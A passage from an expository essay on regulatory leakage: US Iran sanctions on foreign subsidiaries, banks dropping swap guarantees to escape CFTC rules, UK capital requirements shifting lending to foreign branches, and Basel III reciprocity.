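The new ban, which appears in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Prohibitions on foreign entities owned or controlled by* US persons, applies to the subsidiary's own dealings. A foreign company that a US person owns or controls may not knowingly do business with Iran's government, or with anyone under that government's jurisdiction, if the same deal would be illegal for an American. A US person owns or controls a company if it:

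- holds at least half of the shares, by votes or value;
- holds a majority of the seats on the board; or
- otherwise controls the company's actions, policies or personnel decisions.

A parent with 45% of the shares can still be responsible for a foreign subsidiary if it holds most of the board seats. It can no longer avoid that responsibility by hiring only foreign managers.

According to Williams, sanctions before 1986 had already used an ownership test, covering foreign companies that American companies owned or controlled, and the Cuban sanctions still did in 2007. *OFAC Consolidated Note on 560.215 and 560.556* describes the Iran programme as the only one under the main modern sanctions statute to extend most of its prohibitions to such companies. Under other programmes, an independently run subsidiary may still be free to do what its parent cannot.

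OFAC explains that the civil penalty for a subsidiary's violation falls on the American parent, to the same extent as if the parent had made the deal itself. This makes enforcement much easier, since US authorities may have little power over a Cayman company with staff in Dubai but can collect a fine from a parent in Houston. It also changes the parent's incentives. Under the 1995 rules, a parent protected itself by staying out of its subsidiary's Iranian business, but after 2012 it had good reason to investigate that business and stop it.

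Section 218 could not solve the problem Williams described, because an oilfield company with no American owner falls outside the ownership test. The United States instead threatened many such companies with "secondary" sanctions, which can cut a foreign company off from American banks or customers if it does certain business with Iran.

### The 2016 licence and the EU blocking statute

The ban on subsidiaries lasted a little over three years before the executive branch largely suspended it. In January 2016, as part of the international agreement on Iran's nuclear programme, OFAC issued General License H. The licence expressly allowed foreign companies with American owners to do most kinds of business with Iran again while their parents generally remained under the embargo, which reopened the gap of 1995. It also let a parent change its company policies so that its subsidiaries could use the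 licence.

Trump withdrew from the nuclear agreement in May 2018. OFAC revoked the licence in June and gave subsidiaries until November 4 to wind down their Iranian business. Because Congress had put the ban in a statute, no president could repeal it alone, but the power to grant licences let one administration suspend most of it and the next restore it.

The European Union responded in August 2018 by adding the American sanctions on Iran, including the 2012 Act, to its blocking statute, a regulation dating from 1996, when the main dispute was over sanctions on Cuba. The statute forbids companies incorporated in the EU to comply with the foreign laws it lists, unless the European Commission authorises them to because refusing would cause serious damage. European courts may not enforce foreign judgments based on the listed laws, and companies can sue for losses they suffer when those laws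 are applied.

In late 2018, an American manufacturer could face an American penalty if its German subsidiary kept supplying an Iranian customer. But if the subsidiary stopped because of the American ban, it would violate the EU's blocking statute. A subsidiary in Dubai faced no such conflict because the statute did not cover it.

The blocking statute does not force anyone to trade with Iran, so the German company could still leave for commercial reasons, and many companies had plausible ones. The Court of Justice of the European Union narrowed this option in 2021, in a case between an Iranian bank and Telekom Deutschland. It held that a company need not explain why it ends a contract, but if the evidence suggests that it was complying with American sanctions, the company must prove that it was not.

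### Why the guarantee brought swaps under US rules

A swap is a contract in which two parties make payments that depend on something uncertain, such as an interest rate. Suppose a company with a $100 million variable-rate loan agrees to pay a bank a fixed 4% a year on that amount in return for the market rate. If the market rate rises to 6%, the bank owes the company a net $2 million for the year, which offsets the higher cost of the loan. A credit default swap is more like insurance, because the seller pays if a borrower defaults.

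The buyer depends on the seller's ability to pay, perhaps for many years. In 2008 the insurer American International Group (AIG) nearly failed because of credit default swaps that a subsidiary had traded largely through its London office. AIG had guaranteed the swaps and survived only with about $182 billion of public support. Lehman Brothers had guaranteed swaps for its European arm, which had nearly 130,000 derivatives contracts outstanding when it collapsed.

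Congress responded in 2010 with the Dodd-Frank Act, which required many common swaps to trade on electronic platforms open to all buyers and sellers. It made the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the main American derivatives regulator, responsible for carrying out much of the law. The Act's swaps rules apply abroad only where the activity has a "direct and significant" connection with American commerce or where the CFTC needs to prevent evasion.

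The CFTC's *Interpretive Guidance and Policy Statement Regarding Compliance With Certain Swap Regulations* (2013) used a US guarantee as one sign of such a connection. If a London affiliate owes a French bank $50 million and cannot pay, the guarantee lets the French bank collect from the parent in New York, so an American bank bears the loss on a trade made in London. *U.S. Banks Book Trades Abroad to Bypass U.S. Regulation* (Levinson, 2015), a Reuters investigation, reported that nearly all such swaps had a parent's guarantee at the time. The test therefore seemed likely to cover almost all of American banks' overseas trading.

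### How the banks removed the guarantees

The largest banks had a lot to lose from open trading. Swaps dealing earned sixteen global banks an estimated $40 billion to $60 billion a year, and the new platforms would let in competitors and push down fees. The five largest American banks met CFTC officials more than 300 times while the agency was drafting its rules.

A former bank official told Levinson that in 2012 the banks' lead lawyer, Edward Rosen, asked on a call what would happen "if you just stop guaranteeing these transactions?" Rosen said the idea came up only after the CFTC issued its final guidance. Levinson reports that a footnote in the guidance limited guarantees to "explicit" promises of support. The banks concluded they could avoid the rules by removing the word "guarantee" and equivalent terms from their contracts.

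This worked for swaps between a bank's foreign affiliate and foreign clients or dealers. A swap with an American client stayed under US rules wherever the bank booked it. The affiliate also had to be a separate company, because a foreign branch is legally part of the bank, as the CFTC (2020) later repeated.

Michael Beaton, a derivatives lawyer, estimated that the five banks had changed "hundreds of thousands" of contracts by mid-2014. Some clients objected. GlobalCapital's *London-based affiliates seek to maintain parent entity guarantees* reports that some looked for a reading of the law that would let them keep the guarantee while avoiding American trading platforms. JP Morgan told one hedge fund to sign or find another bank, and the fund signed. Bank of America told clients that it would book all swaps in euros and sterling through its London affiliate from November 25, 2014, but said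 it had not forced anyone to move.

### How much trading moved

American banks' monthly trading of euro interest rate swaps with other dealers fell from over $1 trillion in January 2013 to $125 billion in August 2014, a drop of nearly 90%. Levinson took these figures from the International Swaps and Derivatives Association, the industry's trade body. By the end of 2014, some American swaps markets had lost 95% of their volume in less than two years.

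According to Levinson, the banks were trading as much as before, but their London affiliates' trades now appeared in the data as trades by European banks. If all the missing euro trades reappeared in London, the leakage rate in that market was close to one. No published figure compares the London affiliates' gains with the drop, and some trades may have gone to banks that really were European. Still, this is clear evidence of migration, because the banks rewrote the contracts in response to the rule and the trades shifted soon afterwards.

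Banks mainly changed the legal location of the trades. The people arranging a swap could stay in New York as long as the bank booked it to a foreign company. Whether the risk left the United States is disputed. The Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association, a banking lobby, told its members to argue that removing guarantees reduced the "perceived transmission of risk" to the American financial system. A parent company that hasn't guaranteed its subsidiary's swaps has no legal duty to pay, but it may pay anyway to protect its reputation. In 2007, for example, the investment firm Bear Stearns lent money to two failing Cayman Islands funds that it had no obligation to support.

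The banks also had commercial reasons for the change, though these still suggest that the rule caused it. Executives told Levinson that European trading venues were refusing to admit American banks for fear of CFTC jurisdiction, and that foreign clients were threatening to use other banks.

### Why ownership is harder to give up

To remove a guarantee, the banks only had to change the wording of contracts and persuade clients to accept more risk. Investors told Levinson that prices barely changed. Clients may have assumed that a large bank would rescue its London affiliate even without a written promise. They also had few alternatives because a small group of dealers controlled the market.

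Suppose a London affiliate earns $400 million a year. Without the guarantee, its parent still receives the profits and runs the business. To escape an ownership test, the parent would have to sell a controlling stake. It would receive a fair price but lose more than half of the future profits and its control over a business that serves its own clients.

The CFTC's *Margin Requirements for Uncleared Swaps for Swap Dealers and Major Swap Participants* (2016) used a version of this test. Margin is collateral that the parties to a swap provide so that each can cover its losses if the other defaults. Uncleared swaps have no clearing house between the two parties. The rule denied an exemption to any foreign dealer whose results appear in the consolidated accounts of an American ultimate parent, with or without a guarantee. The commissioners adopted it by 2 votes to 1 (CFTC 2016).

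Consolidated accounts are a convenient basis for a test because companies already prepare them and auditors check them. Consumer and reform groups still worried about private partnerships that do not publish consolidated accounts and vehicles kept off the parent's balance sheet. The CFTC replied that accounting reforms since the financial crisis had brought more of these vehicles into the accounts, and that every foreign dealer with an American ultimate parent was already included in consolidated accounts. Because the test applies only to groups with an American ultimate parent, a group could also escape it by moving that parent abroad, but that is a far bigger step than editing a contract.

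The consolidation test applied to margin but did not extend the rule on open trading platforms. In October 2016 the CFTC proposed using the test to decide which foreign companies must count their swaps towards the threshold for registering as dealers, but it never adopted the proposal, according to Sullivan & Cromwell's *CFTC Finalizes Rule for Cross-Border Swaps*.

### The 2020 revision

In July 2020 the CFTC adopted a narrower test for registration. A foreign affiliate with a US guarantee still had to count its swaps towards the registration threshold. An affiliate without a guarantee generally had to count all its swap dealing only if it was a "significant risk subsidiary", a new category that replaced the "conduit affiliate" in the 2013 guidance, as Cleary Gottlieb's *CFTC Finalizes New Cross-Border Swap Rules* explains.

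| | What it governs | Which foreign affiliates it covers because of their US parent |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 guidance | Most swaps rules, including platform trading | Those with a US guarantee, and conduits for US affiliates |
| 2016 margin rule | Collateral for uncleared swaps | Dealers with a US guarantee or in a US parent's consolidated accounts |
| October 2016 proposal | Dealer registration | Those with a US guarantee or in a US parent's consolidated accounts; never adopted |
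| 2020 rule | Dealer registration and some related duties | Those with a US guarantee, and significant risk subsidiaries |

A significant risk subsidiary is a large foreign subsidiary of an American group with at least $50 billion in assets. The category excludes subsidiaries that face comparable capital and margin rules where they operate, and those in groups that the Federal Reserve supervises. *Statement of Chairman Heath P. Tarbert* (Tarbert, 2020) argues that the test would cover a company like AIG that ran its swaps through a foreign affiliate without a guarantee. That is plausible for an insurer or an energy company. But the Federal Reserve supervises all five banks in Levinson's investigation, so the category excludes their London affiliates.

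Two commissioners dissented. *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Dan M. Berkovitz* (2020) objected that American dealers could avoid the CFTC's rules by booking swaps with foreign clients in offshore affiliates. *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Rostin Behnam* (2020) argued that Congress had told the CFTC to regulate swap dealing itself and had not allowed it to leave the job to bank supervisors. Behnam also pointed out that Tarbert had warned elsewhere of a "whack-a-mole" problem in which risky business moves to less regulated companies. The advocacy group Better Markets had complained in its *Comment Letter on Cross Border Application of the Registration Thresholds* that the draft would exclude "almost all" foreign companies included in American groups' accounts.

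The Federal Reserve can limit the risk a bank takes anywhere in the world, which partly answers the concern about another bailout. This power does not replace the rule on open platforms, which was also meant to increase competition. The 2020 rule left platform trading, clearing and reporting to later rulemaking, so it did not close the gap that the banks used in 2013 and 2014.

### Host governments and foreign rules

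Foreign governments objected before the CFTC had finished its guidance. In October 2012 the finance ministers of Britain, France and Japan and the European Commission warned that the guidance could drive business back into "less efficient regional or national markets". Regulators in Australia, Hong Kong and Singapore feared that it would fragment markets and burden companies with duplicate rules. Jill Sommers, a CFTC commissioner, joked that the agency's staff seemed to be following an "Intergalactic Commerce Clause", suggesting that they were claiming too much authority abroad.

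The banks also argued that their affiliates were already subject to foreign rules. This argument was weak in 2013, when many countries were still writing their rules and a bank could move a trade to London before the equivalent European rule applied. Tarbert noted that nearly all of the G20 countries had adopted similar rules by 2020. This made the argument much stronger, at least where someone had checked that the foreign rule was comparable and enforced.

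The CFTC's compromise was "substituted compliance", which lets a company satisfy an American requirement by following a foreign one that the CFTC has judged comparable. An American bank's London affiliate could therefore meet the 2016 margin rule by following European margin rules. The affiliate would still be bound by the American rule, whereas removing a guarantee could take it outside the rule. The day before the CFTC approved its 2013 guidance, its chairman and the European commissioner for financial markets announced a "path forward" on their overlapping rules, according to Sidley's *CFTC Adopts Final Cross-Border Guidance and Exemptive Order* (2013). Bank supervisors have used reciprocity to similar effect for foreign branches.

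Substituted compliance was possible for swaps because the governments agreed on the goal and disagreed mostly about whose rules applied. They had no such agreement on Iran in 2018. The EU wanted its companies to keep trading with Iran, so it had no comparable embargo that an American company's German subsidiary could follow instead of the US one.

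## UK bank capital rules and foreign branches

A foreign branch is legally part of the bank that owns it, so an American bank could not escape the US swaps rules by trading through one. In Britain, the same legal fact put the branches of foreign banks outside British capital requirements. French regulators, for example, decided how much capital a French bank needed for its London branch. If the bank also owned a British subsidiary, which is a separate company, the subsidiary had to meet British requirements, which were often higher. Both branches and subsidiaries reported their loans to the Bank of England, so researchers could estimate how much lending moved from one to the other.

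### What a capital requirement does

A bank funds its loans with deposits, other borrowing, and capital, which is mostly shareholders' money and profits the bank has kept. When borrowers default, capital absorbs the losses first. A capital requirement sets the minimum capital a bank must have as a percentage of its risk-weighted assets, a total that counts risky loans more heavily than safe ones.

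Suppose a bank has £10 million of capital and must hold capital equal to at least 10% of its risk-weighted assets. It can have up to £100 million of those assets. If regulators raise the requirement to 11%, the same capital supports only about £91 million, so a bank at the limit must either raise another £1 million of capital or cut its risk-weighted assets by about £9 million. Selling new shares is expensive, partly because investors may take the sale as a sign of trouble, so many banks cut their lending instead.

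In the years before the 2008 financial crisis, most countries applied the international minimum capital requirement of 8% to every bank. The UK's Financial Services Authority (FSA), then the country's bank regulator, instead set a separate requirement for each bank it supervised. *Does Macro-Prudential Regulation Leak?* (Aiyar, Calomiris and Wieladek, 2014) uses confidential records of these requirements from 1998 to 2007. The requirements ranged from 8% to 23% and averaged 10.8%.

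The FSA's capital requirements applied to 104 banks in the sample, 48 of them UK-owned and 56 subsidiaries of foreign banks. They did not apply to the 173 branches of foreign banks, whose home regulators typically required a capital ratio of 8%. The average branch was much smaller than the average regulated bank, but branches did at least 40% of the lending in four of the 14 industries in the data. They would have done most of that lending regardless of the FSA's requirements.

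### How regulated banks responded

A regulator might raise a bank's capital requirement because its loans are going bad, and the bank might then lend less because of the bad loans rather than the higher requirement.

The timing of changes in a bank's capital requirement seems to have had little to do with how much the bank was lending. Later reviews of the FSA's shortcomings, including an inquiry into the failure of the bank Northern Rock, found that its supervisors had concentrated on how banks organised themselves and reported information, and were not required to analyse a bank's growth or profits in any depth. Aiyar and colleagues also found that changes in a bank's loan losses did not predict changes in its requirement. Smaller and more specialised banks did tend to have higher requirements, so the levels were not random.

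The researchers counted only loans to businesses outside finance. To account for changes in demand, they tracked employment in the industries each bank lent to. Raising a bank's capital requirement by one percentage point reduced its lending growth by a total of 5.7 to 8 percentage points over about a year. Banks did not raise noticeably more capital, so they seem to have met the stricter requirements mainly by holding fewer or safer assets.

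### Matching each branch to its competitors

A branch that lends to farmers gains little when regulated banks stop lending to hotels. For each branch, Aiyar and colleagues therefore built a "reference group" of regulated banks, weighted by the industries in which the branch itself lent. They calculated the change in requirements that this group faced as:

change for the branch's competitors = sum over industries of (share of the branch's loans in the industry × average change in requirement among regulated banks lending to it)

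In the average for each industry, a bank counts in proportion to its share of regulated lending there.

Suppose a branch makes 70% of its loans to manufacturers and 30% to property companies. The FSA raises the requirement by one point for banks that do half of all regulated lending to manufacturers, and leaves it unchanged for banks that lend to property companies. The average rise is 0.5 points in manufacturing and zero in property. Weighted by the branch's lending, its competitors therefore face a rise of 0.7 × 0.5, or 0.35 points. For a second branch that lends only to property companies, the figure is zero. If the first branch then expands and the second does not, the higher requirement is a likely reason.

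The researchers next estimated how much of the change in the competitors' lending was due to the requirements, and measured how branches responded to that part alone. Otherwise, a recession, for example, could hide leakage by reducing lending by both branches and regulated banks. When stricter requirements cut the competitors' lending by 1%, the average branch increased its own by about 3%. The estimates ranged from 2.7% to 3.3% across six versions of the calculation, with different controls for economic conditions in Britain and the branch's home country.

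### How the estimate of one third adds up

A 3% rise in lending at a small branch is much less money than a 1% fall at a large bank. To convert these percentages into a leakage rate, the researchers accounted for the number and size of lenders of each kind.

| | Average lending | Change | Change per lender | Number | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulated banks | £9.5 billion | −1% | −£95 million | 104 | −£9.88 billion |
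| Foreign branches | £630 million | +3% | +£18.9 million | 173 | +£3.27 billion |

The leakage rate is 3.27/9.88, or about 33% (the published figure is 32.9%, a difference due to rounding). The requirements therefore still reduced lending, by about two thirds of the fall among regulated banks.

Aiyar and colleagues regard one third as a lower bound, because companies could also borrow from banks abroad or sell bonds. But the calculation may overstate the branches' contribution. It applies the same 3% to every branch, whereas a small branch can grow by a large percentage by making a few more loans. If small branches produced most of the response, multiplying 3% by the average branch's lending gives too high a total.

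The estimate also comes from requirements that changed for one bank at a time. A bank may cut its lending sharply when its requirement rises and its competitors' do not, because it is then at a disadvantage. If every regulated bank faced the same rise, each might cut less. However, other regulated banks did not noticeably take over the lost business. The researchers suggest that foreign branches were better placed to take it over because their capital requirements were lower.

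### Movement within banking groups and between competitors

Some foreign banks had both a subsidiary and a branch in the UK. They could respond to a stricter requirement by moving a loan from the subsidiary's books to the branch's, much as American banks moved swaps to their London affiliates. The borrower might hardly notice. Alternatively, the borrower might go to a competitor's branch.

In *Identifying channels of credit substitution when bank capital requirements are varied*, Aiyar, Calomiris and colleagues (2014) matched branches and subsidiaries to their parent companies to separate a branch's response to its sister subsidiary's requirement from its response to other banks' requirements. When the FSA raised a subsidiary's requirement by one percentage point, lending growth at its sister branch rose by about 30 to 40 percentage points over a year. Branches also responded to stricter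 requirements at unrelated banks, but less strongly.

The sister branch could take over a loan cheaply and keep a valuable customer within the group. It could also learn of the new requirement in advance, while competitors did not know about it because the FSA kept the requirements confidential.

But only 21 branches had a sister subsidiary, while 96 did not. The unrelated branches therefore accounted for more of the total, even though each responded less.

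| Where the lending went | Share of the fall in regulated lending |
|---|---|
| From a subsidiary to its sister branch | 12.9% |
| From other regulated banks to branches with a sister subsidiary | 8.1% |
| From regulated banks to branches without one | 22.1% |
| Total | 43.1% |

The total is higher than the first estimate because this method allows different kinds of branch to respond differently. The gap between 33% and 43% gives a reasonable idea of how much these figures depend on the method.

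Regulators could stop transfers within a group by making each foreign bank choose between a branch and a subsidiary. On these figures, that would remove 12.9 points of leakage and leave the other 30.2. It could even increase leakage if groups kept the branch instead of the subsidiary, since more of their lending would then be outside British rules.

Lending may also be slow to return. Sister branches expanded when a subsidiary's capital requirement rose but did not shrink when it fell, so a temporary increase could move business permanently. The researchers could not confirm this pattern in their more detailed tests, which had less data for each comparison.

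### Doubts about the estimates and about the harm

Commenting on the companion paper when it appeared, Isabel Schnabel, then at the University of Mainz, pointed out that the pattern was hard to see in national figures. When average UK capital requirements rose sharply around the end of 2003, domestic banks' lending to businesses kept growing while foreign banks' lending shrank. If lending had leaked to branches, foreign lending should have held up better than domestic lending. Schnabel accepted that this simple comparison did not control for other influences, such as conditions in the foreign banks' home countries. The comparison is a reason for caution about the size of the leakage, but the matched data are better evidence that some occurred.

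Ester Faia of Goethe University Frankfurt questioned whether leakage is bad at all. If other lenders step in when regulated banks cut back, companies can still borrow, which makes the economy more resilient. Whether leakage undermines a capital requirement depends on the requirement's purpose. If regulators want to slow a lending boom, every loan that moves to a foreign branch weakens the policy. But a policy meant to help British banks survive losses can succeed even when lending moves, because those banks will hold more capital for each pound they lend. Borrowers may then depend more on branches with less capital behind their loans, but a foreign bank would bear the losses first.

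The two aims can conflict in a recession. Schnabel noted that leakage is unwelcome in a boom but helpful in a crisis, when foreign lenders can replace some of the credit that domestic banks withdraw.

### Why the home regulator matters

Danisewicz, Reinhardt and Sowerbutts (2015), in *On a tight leash*, studied what happened to lending in the UK when a foreign bank's home country, rather than the UK, tightened its rules. To rule out differences between parent companies, they compared branches and subsidiaries of the same groups, 103 in all, using data from 1997 to 2014.

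A subsidiary has its own capital and a board that must approve a decision to cut lending, while a branch has neither, so the parent can give it orders directly. When home regulators tightened capital requirements, branches reduced the growth of their lending to other banks in the UK by 6.3 percentage points more than subsidiaries did. The difference appeared only in the same quarter.

Danisewicz and colleagues found no significant difference in lending to borrowers other than banks. They suggest that banks protect their relationships with these borrowers because the relationships are more profitable, and because borrowers that are banks can easily find a new lender. The result therefore shows that home rules can affect branches quickly, but not that they would have stopped the leakage in business lending. It also rests on only 19 cases in which a home country tightened its capital rules.

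### Reciprocity under Basel III

After the financial crisis, the Basel Committee, which brings together bank regulators from major economies, agreed on the Basel III rules. One of them is the countercyclical capital buffer, extra capital that banks build up when lending grows dangerously fast. Regulators can cut the buffer to zero in a crisis so that banks can absorb losses and keep lending. Countries phased it in between 2016 and 2019.

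The designers knew about the problem with branches. Paul Tucker, then deputy governor of the Bank of England, warned in 2011 that foreign lenders would dilute a national buffer if they were "completely free to step into the gap".

Their answer was reciprocity, under which the country where the borrower is located, the host, sets the buffer rate for lending there. Each foreign bank's home regulator applies that rate to the bank's loans in the host country. If Britain sets a rate of 2%, French regulators must make a French bank hold the extra capital for its British loans, whether it lends through a London branch or directly from Paris. The home regulator may require more than the host's rate but not less. The Basel Committee's *Countercyclical capital buffers* (2026) stresses that reciprocity transfers no power between countries, because the home regulator still enforces the rule.

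A bank that lends in several countries has one overall buffer, which is a weighted average:

bank's buffer rate = sum over countries of (share of relevant exposures in the country × the country's rate)

The relevant exposures are mainly loans to companies and households, weighted by how much capital they require. Suppose a bank has 40% of them in a country with a 2% rate and the other 60% in countries where the rate is zero. Its buffer is:

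0.40 × 2% + 0.60 × 0% = 0.8%

If the bank has £50 billion of risk-weighted assets, it needs £400 million of extra capital, or 0.8%. A bank that lends only in the first country has a buffer of 2%. The first bank's lower average gives it no advantage in that country, because both banks need about the same extra capital for a similar loan there.

Under reciprocity, a borrower can't avoid the buffer by moving from a British bank to a foreign branch. Regulators don't have to decide whether the branch is related to a regulated subsidiary, which is useful because much of the leakage went to competitors. Reciprocity also doesn't require one country to enforce its rules against a company in another, as the US ownership test for Iran sanctions does.

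### What happens above 2.5%

A host country can set a buffer above 2.5%, but other countries only have to match it up to 2.5%. The higher rate applies in full to domestic banks and to local subsidiaries of foreign banks. If home regulators do no more than Basel III requires, foreign banks' branches again have an advantage.

| Lender in the host country | Buffer on local loans at a 2% host rate | Buffer on local loans at a 4% host rate |
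|---|---|---|
| Domestic bank | 2% | 4% |
| Local subsidiary of a foreign bank | 2% | 4% |
| Branch of a foreign bank | 2% | 2.5%, unless the home regulator chooses to match the rest |
| Lender that is not a bank | None | None |

Aiyar and colleagues were concerned about the cap on mandatory reciprocity because branches had responded so strongly in the UK. The cap has mattered little in Europe so far. According to *Voluntary reciprocity of macroprudential measures* (Baptista, Herbert and colleagues, 2026), no authority has ever set a rate above 2.5%. This could mean that nobody has needed a higher rate, or that regulators expect lending to shift to foreign branches if they set one. In 2022, the European Systemic Risk Board, the EU body that monitors risks to the whole financial system, proposed removing the cap.

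The Basel arrangement also covers only this buffer. In the two UK studies, regulators set requirements for individual banks based on how those banks were run, and foreign regulators have no duty to copy such requirements. If British regulators raised one bank's requirement today for similar reasons, foreign branches could still take some of its business.

The EU goes further than Basel III by also requiring its members to match certain rules on property loans. Since 2015 the Systemic Risk Board has been able to recommend that they match other measures, and by the end of 2025 it had done so for 28. A country that declines must explain why, and regulators can exempt banks that lend little in the country that adopted the measure.

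### Has reciprocity reduced leakage?

The evidence is thin. The UK data end in 2007, nine years before countries began to phase in the buffer. Aiyar and colleagues expected that reciprocity, if regulators enforced it, would eliminate leakage through branches, but they could not test this.

The European review mainly measures whether regulators take part. In the first two years of the voluntary system, 13 of 28 countries fully complied by matching the recommended measures, and most of the others gave explanations the board accepted. From July 2021 to June 2023, all 30 participating countries received the top grade for compliance. In a survey by Baptista and colleagues, national authorities also said the system worked, in the sense that countries largely matched one another's measures.

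High participation is necessary for reciprocity to work, but it does not show how much lending stayed with regulated banks as a result. The 25 respondents also help run the system, which gives them some reason to think well of it. Their most common complaint was about data. Many had trouble identifying which of their banks' loans a foreign measure covered, so even a regulator that has agreed to match a rule may struggle to apply it.

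Europe's uneven early use of reciprocity could provide a better test. Researchers could compare lending by branches from countries that matched a measure with lending by branches from countries that did not, before and after it took effect. If lending by the second group grew more, the difference would be a reasonable estimate of the leakage that reciprocity prevented. However, the countries that declined to match a measure often had little lending at stake, so the two groups might not be similar enough to compare.

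### Lenders that are not banks

Reciprocity coordinates the rules of bank regulators, so it does not cover lenders that none of them supervise as banks. Companies can sell bonds or shares to investors, and companies and households can borrow from "shadow banks", which make loans but do not take deposits.

Aiyar and colleagues found that UK industries whose banks faced stricter capital requirements did not issue more bonds or shares. Many companies are too small to sell bonds, and a loan from another bank is a closer substitute. The FSA was also changing requirements for only a few banks at a time, so most borrowers could find another bank. But in 2009, when nearly all banks were under pressure, UK bank lending collapsed while companies' sales of bonds and shares soared. The study did not measure loans from shadow banks.

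In *Fintech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and the Rise of Shadow Banks*, Buchak, Matvos and colleagues (2018) found that shadow banks' share of new American mortgages nearly doubled between 2007 and 2015. Traditional banks withdrew most from the places where new regulation burdened them most, and shadow banks partly filled the gap. Using a model of the mortgage market, the researchers attributed about 60% of shadow banks' growth to regulation and about 30% to better technology, such as online applications.

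The 60% figure is the share of shadow banks' growth attributed to regulation, whereas a leakage rate is the share of the lending banks cut because of regulation that shadow banks replace. If shadow banks add $100 billion of lending, $60 billion of it because of regulation, the leakage rate is 50% if regulation cut bank lending by $120 billion and 100% if it cut bank lending by $60 billion. The estimate also covers more than capital requirements, since banks faced lawsuits over earlier mortgages and closer supervision during the same years. It depends on a model's assumptions about how borrowers would have behaved without any of these pressures.

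Even so, the American result suggests that the UK studies may have missed a leakage route that has since become more important. Schnabel warned that stopping leakage between banks would probably push more lending to capital markets and shadow banks. If she is right, a study that looked only at foreign branches would overstate how well reciprocity works.
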